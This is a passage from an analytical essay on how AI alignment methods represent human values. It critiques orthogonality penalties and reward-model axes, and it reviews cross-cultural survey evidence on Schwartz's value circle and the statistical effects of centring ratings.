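The penalty may also do more than remove dependence. Xu and colleagues found that the penalized updates had cosines nearer to zero than ordinary updates and also lay closer together. Perpendicular vectors can lie close together only if they are short, so the penalty may have helped partly by keeping the updates small. A comparison with a penalty on update size alone would help test this.

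### Does the penalty remove help as well as harm?

The reasoning behind the penalty has a more basic problem. Xu and colleagues define the interference between two values as the average inner product of their gradients, and say that a large average indicates strong interference. But by the earlier formula for small training steps, a large positive inner product means a step for one value also lowers the loss for the other, so training on the first value helps the second.

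Other researchers do use the sign. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls a negative product interference and a positive one synergy. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposed that networks share parameters where gradients agree and separate them where gradients conflict. In the VC-Soup paper, Xu and colleagues themselves describe conflict as a negative product.

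Suppose the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness both have length 1, and their cosine is either 0.6 or −0.6. The developer takes a step for both values, either using the gradients as they are or first removing the harmlessness gradient's component along the helpfulness gradient. The table shows how far each loss falls, in multiples of the step size.

| Gradients | Update | Helpfulness loss falls by | Harmlessness loss falls by |
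|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (0.6) | Unchanged | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Agree (0.6) | Made orthogonal | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Conflict (−0.6) | Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Conflict (−0.6) | Made orthogonal | 1.00 | 0.04 |

When the gradients agree, both values improve less with orthogonality than without it. When they conflict, orthogonality protects helpfulness, but harmlessness barely improves because the helpfulness step still works against it. Real training takes thousands of steps, which can improve harmlessness in other ways, so these shortfalls may be smaller.

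Xu and colleagues' proof doesn't settle whether value axes should be independent. They split an update into a useful part and an "interference component" that arises from correlation with the other value, then assume that more correlation means a greater loss of reward. If the interference component were helpful, the same algebra would give the opposite result.

The best evidence for separation comes from *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They first train a model for harmlessness, find the directions in its weights that this training uses most, and restrict later training to directions that the harmlessness training hardly uses. Ordinary DPO gave a harmlessness rate of 71% and a helpfulness win rate of 60%. With the restriction, the rates were 94% and 66%. Lin and colleagues treat any nonzero inner product as conflict, even a positive one, but harmlessness and helpfulness conflict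 so often that this mistake may matter little here.

Even in this experiment, orthogonality alone was not enough to protect harmlessness. Lin and colleagues note that a direction with almost no influence at first can become important once training strengthens it, so they choose how many directions to allow for the second value by checking how much the harmlessness reward changes. When they increased the number from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from 94% to 81%.

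With three values, there is clearer evidence of help that a penalty could remove. These scores come from the VC-Soup paper, which added honesty to the other two:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Honesty only | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
| Ordinary updates, merged | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| Multi-Value Alignment | 2.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
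| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

Training for honesty alone raised helpfulness by 1.7 points. Compared with ordinary merging, Multi-Value Alignment did much better on helpfulness and harmlessness but somewhat worse on honesty. This is roughly what one would expect if its penalty removes both the harmful and the helpful effects that training for one value has on another, though one comparison can't establish that explanation.

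VC-Soup takes nearly the opposite approach. For each pair of responses, Xu and colleagues compute how much better the preferred response scores on each value, after putting the scores on a common scale. They keep the pair only if the vector of these gaps points in a similar direction to (1, 1, …, 1), the case where every value improves equally. With two values, a cosine threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs in which both values improve. The resulting updates were more similar to one another than ordinary updates, but they merged better. VC-Soup beat Multi-Value Alignment on all three values.

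So updates don't need to be independent to combine well. But the comparison changes the training data as well as the geometry. The filter discards cases in which values conflict, so the model gets less practice at trading one value off against another.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that values share useful parts. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter for particular values. In most cases, disabling the heads for one value hurt performance on another value more than disabling unrelated heads did. Some heads served both harmlessness and honesty, and in those heads the two values' directions partly conflicted. A penalty that ignores the sign of the inner product would discourage both helpful and conflicting overlap. A penalty on only negative inner products would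 better match the stated aim, and comparing the two would show how much helpful overlap the current one removes.

### Axes taken from preference data

Multi-Value Alignment still needs someone to name the values and collect data for each. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this with what they call decomposed reward models. They took 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or a model had marked one as better, without recording why. They used a language model to turn each response into a vector, then subtracted the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's.

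They then applied principal component analysis to these differences, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w_i$ serves as a reward model that scores a response by how far its vector lies along $w_i$. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so $w_i$ and $-w_i$ are both candidates.

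These axes are more than perpendicular. Measurements along any two of them are also uncorrelated across the data, though not necessarily independent.

To fit a new preference, Luo and colleagues use a few labelled comparisons to decide how much weight each of the top 100 axes gets. They tested this on five attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, with five comparisons for each:

| Method | Accuracy, smaller reward model | Accuracy, larger reward model |
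|---|---|---|
| One trained reward score | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 100 random axes (better of two kinds) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 100 principal components | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Random directions in a space of this size are already nearly orthogonal, and using them as axes gave almost three quarters of the improvement in the smaller model and about a third in the larger one. Luo and colleagues trained a set of reward scores together, but it barely improved on the single score, and they suspect it lacked diversity. The benefit therefore comes partly from having many different axes, whatever they represent, and partly from the structure of the preference data.

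The axes are less useful for auditing, because they don't correspond to values that people would recognize. In the smaller model, one axis was best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, while another was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the thousands of axes by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences. Because the axes don't come from psychological theory, they have no names, and someone has to work out what each one means before auditing it.

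### HIVES: related values together, value directions apart

Kim and colleagues combine both ideas in HIVES, the embedding space at the centre of VALUEFLOW. The value labels in HIVES form a hierarchy, so a text's label is a path such as self-transcendence, then benevolence, then caring. At each level, training pulls together texts that share a stance (for or against) and the same path down to that level. For two matching texts $i$ and $j$, it tries to raise this ratio:

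$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the scaled cosine similarity of the two texts, and $k$ runs over every other text in the batch. The loss is $-\log p_{ij}$, averaged over each text's matches and then over the texts. It is low when texts are more similar to their matches than to the other texts. Averaging over the levels places texts about caring very close together, and texts about benevolence and universalism moderately close, because both values belong to self-transcendence.

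To evaluate the space, Kim and colleagues compute a direction for each value by subtracting the average position of texts against it from the average position of texts for it. They then score every pair of directions:

$$\text{orthogonality}=1-|\cos(v_i,v_j)|$$

A right angle scores 1, the best possible result. Directions that coincide or are exactly opposite score 0. On this measure, Schwartz's circle would do badly even if every angle were exactly as the theory predicts, because ten equally spaced values would average 0.39.

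The training goal conflicts with this measure. At the top level of the hierarchy, training pulls together texts that favour either benevolence or universalism, and does the same with texts that oppose either value. If both pairs of averages move closer, the two values' for-and-against directions become more alike. Texts about the two values could share a region while these directions differed, but this training works against that.

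HIVES is a compromise between making value directions orthogonal and following the value hierarchy. Kim and colleagues report that its value directions are more orthogonal than those of two other embedding models and follow the hierarchy better. They call the low overlap between most values good and the remaining cluster of benevolence and universalism intuitive, although that cluster lowers the orthogonality score.

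Measuring orthogonality is still useful because it detects when value directions fail to separate. If they all mostly represented "morally good", they would nearly coincide, and the space would be useless for distinguishing values. Orthogonality is a poor target once that failure is ruled out, because it penalizes true relations between values as much as spurious ones. The hierarchy doesn't supply the missing conflicts between values either. Power is in a different branch from both universalism and stimulation, so the training labels don't distinguish the power–universalism pair from the power–stimulation pair, although only universalism lies opposite power on the circle. Yet the same paper's steering tests found trade-offs between opposed values.

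### Whether independent parameters imply unrelated values

Defenders of these designs can reply that the designs don't commit them to the view that values are unrelated. Decorrelating two updates is a choice about how to store what the model learned, much as a map can use perpendicular axes for north and east while towns lie anywhere on it. Schwartz's circle also has two perpendicular axes, and every value on it is a mixture of the two, with all the angles between values that the theory requires.

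Results from decomposed reward models support this reply. Luo and colleagues compared the weights of different attributes on the same axes, which were orthogonal by construction. The attributes still showed both compatibility and conflict. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, while the weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with those for the quality of ordinary chat.

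The reply is plausible but harder to apply to Multi-Value Alignment, because each of its updates represents a whole named value. Two independent updates could still affect the same behaviour, since a model's output depends on all its weights together. Xu and colleagues also search the merged models for good trade-offs, which would hardly be necessary if decorrelation had made the values themselves independent.

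However, accepting this reply means giving up part of the original case. If independent parameters imply nothing about how values relate in behaviour, then a developer who turns up security still has to check whether self-direction changed, and an auditor can't assume that each score is unaffected by the others. The argument for combining separately trained parts still holds, because it requires only that the parts do not damage each other.

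## The case for a structure that varies with culture and framework

With either Schwartz's circle or a set of independent axes, the designer fixes the angles between values before studying the people the system will serve. That is a mistake if the angles differ between populations or depend on which list of values the researcher starts with, and there is decent evidence that they do both.

The claim here is that the correlations between values differ across countries. If so, knowing how much someone cares about equality could help predict how much they care about independence in one country but not in another. A difference in priorities alone doesn't change this structure. People in one country may care more about tradition, on average, than people in another, but that doesn't change the angle between tradition and stimulation, because correlations don't depend on averages.

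### How the circle flattens in less developed countries

In the meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues, the five clusters that fit the circle poorly deviated from it in different ways. In two clusters, the ten values formed two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. One of these clusters came almost entirely from the European Social Survey, and 79% of it was Eastern European. In another cluster, with many samples from English-speaking and Latin American countries, all ten values fell in one half of the circle. Even the least compatible pair had an estimated correlation of 0.62, probably because respondents tended to rate everything as important.

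Steinmetz and colleagues concluded that the structure depends on a mixture of culture, questionnaire, survey method and age. Culture alone doesn't explain the clusters, because Eastern European countries also appeared in a cluster that came closer to the circle, and the African, Asian and Arab samples were scattered among several clusters.

Squashing the circle would produce this split into two groups. The two dimensions on which Schwartz and Cieciuch compared cultural groups are diagonals of the circle. One runs from social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) to personal focus (openness and self-enhancement). The other runs from growth (openness and self-transcendence) to self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement). If people hardly differ along the growth axis, the social values cluster at one end of the map and the personal values at the other.

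A small calculation shows how much this changes the angles. Let $S$ be the variance among people along the social–personal axis and $G$ the variance along the growth–protection axis. Treat self-transcendence as social focus plus growth, and openness as growth minus social focus. If the two axes are uncorrelated and there is no measurement error, the correlation between self-transcendence and openness is:

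$$r=\frac{G-S}{G+S}$$

When the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0 and the two groups of values are at a right angle, as in the textbook diagram. As $G$ shrinks towards zero, the correlation falls towards −1.

*Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, 2008) compared samples of students and teachers from 38 countries. Schwartz's theory described the average structure very well, but growth and protection values contrasted more sharply in more developed countries. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) reports that the correlation between growth and protection values in the 2008 study ranged from −0.7 in some samples to −0.2 in others.

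Strack and Dobewall then measured the two axes using 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. They divided the variance in people's answers to 21 questions into three parts: a tendency to rate everything alike, the social–personal axis and the growth–protection axis. The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variance in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. Its share correlated at 0.76 with an index of development. It was below 5% in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. A single question contributes roughly that much (1/21, or 4.8%).

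The social–personal axis did not depend on development in this way. In Slovakia in 2008, it accounted for 29% of the variance and the growth–protection axis for less than 5%. By the formula above, self-transcendence and openness would have a correlation of −0.71 or lower, which corresponds to an angle of at least 135 degrees instead of 90.

Strack and Dobewall used data pooled from all the countries to fix in advance how each question related to the two axes. A low figure therefore shows only that Turkish respondents barely differed from one another along the average European growth axis. They could still differ along some second dimension of their own that the model could not detect.

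The broadest evidence comes from *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018), based on correlations among the four larger groups of values within each of 376 samples from 104 countries. The table compares the average correlations with those for a round circle and for one as flat as Slovakia's.

| Pair | Round circle | Flattened circle (S = 29, G = 5) | Average of 376 samples |
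|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and self-transcendence | 0 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | 0 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | 0 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | 0 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Openness and conservation | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |

If the structure were a perfect circle, all four neighbouring pairs would have the same correlation. In the data, the pairs that share a social or personal focus have correlations about 0.5 higher on average than the pairs that share growth or self-protection. So the typical structure is also flattened, though less than Slovakia's.

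The two opposed pairs at the bottom of the table had negative correlations in all 376 samples. The neighbouring pairs were much less consistent. In the 2012 European data, openness and self-enhancement correlated positively in 14 of 29 countries, and conservation and self-transcendence in 20 of 29. A model builder who copied the neighbouring pairs' correlations from one country could therefore get even the sign wrong in another.

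National income explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in these correlations. In richer countries, the correlations between neighbouring groups were closer to zero, which makes the circle rounder. More schooling had the opposite effect once Rudnev and colleagues controlled for income. They suspect this may be a side effect of the overlap between schooling and income, but the result makes "development" too crude an explanation.

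One reason for the flattening may be that some combinations of values are rare in poorer countries. Rudnev and colleagues cite an earlier study that sorted Europeans into five types by their values. Four of the types, which included about 80% of the people, lay along the line from social to personal focus. The fifth type valued both openness and self-transcendence, and in some less developed countries no respondents belonged to it. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people who worry about survival have less opportunity to pursue growth, so a country's values become more varied as basic needs are met.

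The change in angles can also distort what a value score means. An earlier study found that self-transcendence predicted support for immigration more strongly in richer countries than in poorer ones, but it did not control for openness. In poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence also tend to score low on openness, which may have hidden part of the effect. A value direction learned from one population could mislead in the same way, because it would include whatever else correlates with that value there.

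### Sampling error and poor questionnaires

Schwartz is a co-author of both the 38-country and the 104-country studies, so the dispute is mostly about how large the variation is and how much of it is real. Strack and Dobewall complain that an earlier paper by Schwartz and two colleagues said the circle fit "somewhat less well" in less developed societies, although the correlation between development and the growth–protection conflict in that paper was −0.85.

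Fontaine and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the deviations from the average structure, as the circle's defenders might argue. Sampling error explained some of the deviations but not all of them.

The older survey's format is a more plausible explanation for these failures, because it asked people to rate abstract ideas, which may be hard for anyone with little practice at such tests. Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) report in *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz’s Human Values* that researchers gave a newer, simpler questionnaire to groups in which the older survey had failed to support the theory, including Black South African students and Ugandan teachers. This time the circle appeared, as it later did in the pooled data from 49 cultural groups.

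People's habits in answering could also matter. In Strack and Dobewall's data, the tendency to rate everything alike accounted for between 12% of the variance (in Belgium) and 32% (in Turkey). Samples where this tendency was stronger had less variance on the growth–protection axis, with a correlation of −0.71. People in these samples may feel a conflict between growth and protection that the survey records poorly.

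This reply probably explains part of the flattening, but I doubt it could explain all of it.

Careless answering alone should also shrink the social–personal axis, but that axis doesn't shrink. Random noise would also weaken correlations. In poorer countries, however, conservation and self-transcendence correlate more positively, and openness and self-transcendence correlate more negatively. Rating everything alike can't produce both changes, because it pushes every correlation upwards.

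Rudnev and colleagues also found the same pattern with three different questionnaires, so separate flaws in each questionnaire are unlikely to explain it. Even in the 49-group study, every group that did not match the pooled map differed from it on the growth–protection dimension.

Another defence of the circle is that it may describe individuals better than populations. Rudnev and colleagues cite a study in which more than 70% of European respondents had value profiles that fitted the circle quite well, and another that found the same for almost every individual in British, American and Iranian samples. If so, most people feel roughly the same tensions between values, though the population may vary mainly along one axis. But the European study found a poorer fit in the south and east, so the regional difference remains.

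### Other lists of values

Schwartz's questionnaires can reveal relations only among the values they include. Tevrüz and colleagues tested a more local list. They had asked people in Turkey why they work and what success means to them, and turned the answers into 23 goals, such as setting up a family or being enriched in knowledge. They then gave these goals, along with one item for each of Schwartz's ten values, to 593 students in Istanbul.

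Schwartz's ten items fell in the predicted order, and the local goals spread around the same circle. But the local list had nothing close to universalism, and it added a new kind of value near openness to change. The students also gave openness and conservation similar priority, which Tevrüz and colleagues took as evidence that the two don't conflict. That inference is weak because two values can have the same average rating and still be negatively correlated across people.

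Moral foundations theory describes morality as a handful of basic concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists usually group care and fairness as "individualizing" concerns, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" concerns, which hold groups together. Because the theory covers only moral concerns, it leaves out power, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz's opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence therefore cannot appear in its data.

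In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewards that match contributions) and surveyed 3,902 people in 19 populations. For each population, they drew a network linking any two moral foundations that were still correlated after accounting for the other four. They then used an algorithm to search for clusters of closely linked foundations.

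In American data, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another, much as the theory predicts. But in 16 of the 19 populations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, while in Peru equality clustered with purity. The foundation most strongly linked to the others was authority in 14 populations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco.

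Some of this variation is probably noise. The samples averaged about 205 people, so each correlation in a network has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14, enough to change which foundation ranks first. The samples may also understate the real differences because they included only people educated enough to complete the surveys online, a limitation the researchers acknowledge (PsyPost, 2024).

*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, however, used data from 30 societies and found the five foundations to be stable across cultures. This is compatible with the results of Atari and colleagues, because the same questions can measure the same five foundations everywhere while the correlations between the foundations differ. Neither study supports independent axes, and Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, summarize the human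 evidence as showing that the foundations are correlated.

The cultural map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel does have perpendicular axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. This might seem to show that two broad dimensions of values are independent, but a right angle can come from the statistical method. Suppose two attitudes, $x$ and $y$, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference are still uncorrelated:

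$$\mathrm{Cov}(x+y,\,x-y)=\mathrm{Var}(x)-\mathrm{Var}(y)=0$$

Principal component analysis always produces perpendicular axes, and varimax rotation keeps them perpendicular while making them easier to interpret. The axes would therefore be at right angles however closely the underlying attitudes were related. To test whether the two dimensions are independent, a researcher would need a method that allows other angles between the axes.

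The map also shows countries rather than people. Tevrüz and colleagues note that Schwartz uses separate dimensions for cultures and individuals, because a person may value self-direction in a culture that stresses obedience. An angle computed from national averages is therefore a poor guide to the trade-offs an individual user faces.

### Learning the structure from data

If no theory supplies the right structure for everyone, one alternative is to learn it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* They inferred a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. Unlike angles, arrows can represent one-way effects.

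They gave the models a questionnaire covering 17 values while varying the role in the prompt, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and the single feature inside the model that they amplified 100-fold. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler parts. Combining 101 roles (including a blank one) with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of answers for each model.

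An algorithm then searched these answers for causal links. It starts by linking every pair of values, removes the link between any two that are independent when some of the others are held fixed, and works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. For comparison, Kang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw a second graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. They tested both graphs on new roles and questions. The table shows how often other values changed after one was steered, depending on whether the graph had predicted a change.

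| Model and method | Learned graph: predicted | Learned graph: not predicted | GPT-4o's graph: predicted | GPT-4o's graph: not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graph was useful but far from precise, since about half of the values it marked as safe changed anyway. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, because linked values changed less often than unlinked ones. One reason for the many unexpected changes is that each intervention directly shifted several values at once. A role prompt shifted an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with just over four for an internal feature.

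This also casts doubt on the arrows, because the algorithm normally assumes that no hidden factor affects two values at once, and a role does. If playing an energy manager makes a model both more ambitious and less anxious, the algorithm may draw an arrow between the two even though neither affects the other. The test also counts a change in either direction as a success, so it can't tell compatible values from opposed ones.

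Kang and colleagues took their "human" value graph from another language model rather than from people, so their comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the models' value structure differs from the human one. Their list also includes items such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism, and achievement is the only item on it that is among Schwartz's ten values.

A structure learned from a model's answers may also fail to represent different cultures. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) queried each of 106 models 150,000 times, using questions based on Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey, and found that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. A graph inferred from such a model might describe only one of the many structures found among people.

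In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with 8 at each end and 28 in the middle, so nobody could rate everything as important.

In this procedure, called a Q-sort, researchers correlate people with one another across the statements, instead of correlating values across people as usual, and then look for shared viewpoints. Zheng and colleagues found three, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement's three coordinates are its places in the typical sorts for these viewpoints, so the axes represent kinds of people rather than values. Because the researchers used a varimax rotation, the independence of the viewpoints is again partly a product of the method.

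The three viewpoints hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues left out any one person, with average correlations of at least 0.95 with the originals. No individual drove the result, but another 35 people might not produce the same three viewpoints. Only five people defined Liberty and Accountability. All the statements were in English, and the researchers had chosen them to cover Schwartz's circle, so the study was not independent of his theory. Zheng and colleagues treat the structure as specific to this sample and set of statements.

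They also compared the human geometry with 12 language models and found little resemblance. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.37. The result is hard to interpret because the human coordinates came from differences between people, while each model's came from differences between ten repeated runs of the same model. Two of the Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no measurable geometry, even though a perfectly consistent ranking is arguably the clearest sign of stable priorities.

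A sample of 35 can reveal shared viewpoints but is much too small to estimate the angles between values. A correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.34, larger than most of the correlations among Schwartz's 19 values. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 takes nearly 400 people in each population. The European Social Survey has around 1,900 people per sample, but few developers have that much data for every group they serve. With less data, a developer could start from the average structure and adjust it as evidence comes in, mainly in the angles between neighbouring groups.

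## How much of the circle comes from the way surveys are scored

Survey researchers usually centre each person's ratings before comparing values. Centring lowers the correlations between values and can make two unrelated values look opposed. A sceptic could therefore argue that centring creates much of the opposition in Schwartz's circle.

Researchers centre because people use rating scales differently. One person may give nearly everything a 5 or a 6, while another stays around 3. If the first rates tradition 5 and the second rates it 4, tradition may still matter more to the second person, relative to their other values. Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs among values, so researchers should measure relative importance. Centring also helps with people who agree with almost any statement, a habit that pushes every correlation up. *Should ratings of the importance of personal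 values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) cites a case from personality research in which, among people with little formal education, raw ratings did not show the five expected traits but centred ratings showed them clearly.

### What centring does to correlations

The four people in the first example had average ratings of 4, 2.25, 3.5 and 2.25 across the four values. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings changes the correlation between benevolence and tradition from exactly zero to −0.75, and the correlation between universalism and tradition from 0.45 to −0.38.

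Much of this is arithmetic. Let $v_1,\dots,v_k$ be the vectors of $k$ values after centring, with one entry per person. Each person's centred ratings add up to zero, so the vectors add up to the zero vector. This remains true after subtracting each value's own mean, which turns cosines into correlations. The squared length of the sum is therefore zero:

$$0=\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|v_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}v_i\cdot v_j$$

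If every vector has length $L$ and the average cosine over all pairs is $\bar c$, the right-hand side equals $kL^2+k(k-1)L^2\,\bar c$. Solving for $\bar c$ gives:

$$\bar c=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation is −0.33 for four values, −0.11 for ten and −0.05 for 20. Random answers would give the same average, and so would value directions in a model after their mean is subtracted. If the vectors differ in length, the average covariance is fixed instead, at minus the average variance divided by $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of values. Strack and Dobewall used raw correlations because they worried about this artificial negative correlation in earlier studies of growth and protection values.

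In the 104-country study by Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, the six correlations among the four larger groups of values averaged −0.32. Centring alone could produce that average, but it couldn't explain why the individual correlations ranged from −0.73 to 0.09.

Centring does not determine which values end up opposed. If people's ratings of ten values were unrelated and equally variable, centring would give every pair a correlation of −0.11. The ten values would then all be equally far apart, which no flat map can show. Ten values spaced evenly around a perfect circle also have an average correlation of −0.11, but their correlations range from 0.81 for neighbours to −1 for opposites.

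In a real sample, chance would bring some pairs of values slightly closer together, and a mapping program might well draw a ring from that. But there are 9!/2 = 181,440 ways to order ten values around a ring, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so chance would not keep producing orders close to the one Schwartz predicted.

There are about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible orders for 19 values around a circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings for their maps, though not for their other analyses, and the pooled map had the predicted order. Centring can't explain that match. But the match is less surprising than it would be if every order were equally likely, because the 19 include closely related values, such as two kinds of benevolence, that were likely to be neighbours anyway.

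### The same values before centring

Borg and Bardi compared raw and centred ratings in six samples. These are the correlations among the ten values before centring:

| Sample | People | Share positive | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| British students, various subjects | 69 | 89% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| British residents | 2,261 | 96% | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
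| American adults | 151 | 76% | −0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Iranian students | 75 | 89% | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| European Social Survey, 29 countries | 54,673 | 98% | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the European data, 44 of the 45 correlations are positive, and even the most opposed pair of values is almost uncorrelated. The meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues also found little opposition in the three clusters that fitted the theory best. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated the correlations between values at opposite points of the circle at −0.20, −0.11 and 0.04. In another cluster, the estimate was −1.00 and 27 of the 45 correlations were negative, which is roughly what one would expect if some of the researchers who supplied the data had already centred it.

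A short calculation shows how much centring changes such figures. Suppose all the values vary equally and are equally related to a person's average rating. Centring then turns a raw correlation $r$ into:

$$r'=\frac{r-s}{1-s},\qquad s=\frac{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}{k}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average raw correlation, and $s$ is the variance of people's average ratings divided by the variance of a single value. In the European data, $s$ is 0.34. The highest correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.35, the average from 0.27 to −0.11, and the lowest from −0.04 to −0.58.

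So subtracting each person's average can turn two unrelated values into strongly opposed ones. In this calculation, it doesn't change how the pairs rank by correlation. Real values differ somewhat in how closely they follow a person's average, so a few pairs may change places.

If the ranking mostly survives, the circle should appear without centring too, and it does. Borg and Bardi mapped the correlations twice, once letting the program place the values freely and once forcing them onto a perfect circle. The table shows the stress, or error, averaged over the six samples:

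| Map | Raw ratings | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Free placement | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Forced onto a perfect circle | 0.141 | 0.098 |

All the maps supported Schwartz's circle. In every sample, centring improved the fit of a perfect circle but slightly worsened the fit of the free map. According to the paper's abstract, centring lowers stress (misfit) in general, but it did so only for the forced circles. Centring therefore makes the ring rounder, but the ring also appears without it.

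With raw ratings, the vectors of the ten values all lean towards a common direction, like the ribs of a half-open umbrella. Their tips still form a ring, and multidimensional scaling maps the distances between the tips. Centring removes the shared lean, so the vectors spread out flat.

### Does a person's average rating mean anything?

Whether −0.04 or −0.58 is closer to the truth depends on why some people give higher ratings than others. If they tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, the raw correlations are too high and centring corrects them. But the raw correlations are right if these people do care more about values of every kind, and centring then makes values look opposed when they aren't.

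In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, Rudnev (2021) simulated ratings to see when centring helps. Centring gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concluded that both centring and not centring can bias the results, and that no general rule is possible. A common factor and correlated values both produce positively correlated ratings, so a researcher with only the ratings can't easily tell which situation applies.

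Borg and Bardi suggest that a high average rating partly reflects how much a person lives by values at all, which should go with a sense of meaning. In the European data, they found that people's average ratings correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about themselves, but only at 0.07 with attending religious services.

A habit of agreeing could explain some of this, because people also answered the question about feeling positive by agreeing or disagreeing. But they answered the question about direction in life on a scale from "not at all" to "completely", and its correlation was about as high. That is evidence of a real difference between people, though anyone who likes to present themselves well would also score high on both. The correlations are small, so most of what the average measures remains unexplained.

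Centring also changes what a single score means. The correlation between tradition and self-rated health was −0.10 before centring and −0.22 afterwards. A high centred score for tradition implies low scores on other values, such as stimulation and hedonism, which both correlated with better health, so the second correlation partly reflects those values. Centring reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life from 0.23 to 0.11.

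If "values" means priorities, centred scores are the right measure, but some opposition is then true by definition, because not every value can have a higher priority than the others. The empirical finding is that the same pairs are consistently the least compatible. The exact size of a negative correlation is much less informative, and a model builder should compare it with $-1/(k-1)$ rather than with zero.

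### What a flat map leaves out

A flat map represents the relations among the ten values well. In the six samples, the stress of the free maps was between 0.04 and 0.10 for raw ratings and between 0.04 and 0.14 for centred ones. Coelho and colleagues use 0.13 as the limit for ten points in two dimensions, so only one map exceeded it, and only slightly. But low stress doesn't mean that two numbers are enough to describe a person.

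The largest omission is the general factor, the component that all the values share. Borg and Bardi found that the first principal component of the raw ratings accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. It correlated at 0.98 or higher with people's average ratings, so centring, which subtracts each person's average, removes nearly all of it.

The map also omits whatever is specific to each value. In the European samples that Strack and Dobewall analysed, the general factor accounted for an average of 19% of the variance in people's answers, the social–personal axis for 19% and the growth–protection axis for 11%. The remaining half lay outside all three. Some of it is measurement error, which is large for single questions, but some must reflect real differences in what people value. A person can care deeply about nature and very little about tolerance, although both belong to universalism.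 A learned space with only two dimensions would have to give that person a single position for both.

### Whether the circle exists within one person

Two values can be negatively correlated across people without anyone feeling a conflict between them. If half of a population grew up in families that prized tradition and the other half in families that prized adventure, tradition and stimulation would be negatively correlated even if nobody had ever had to choose between them.

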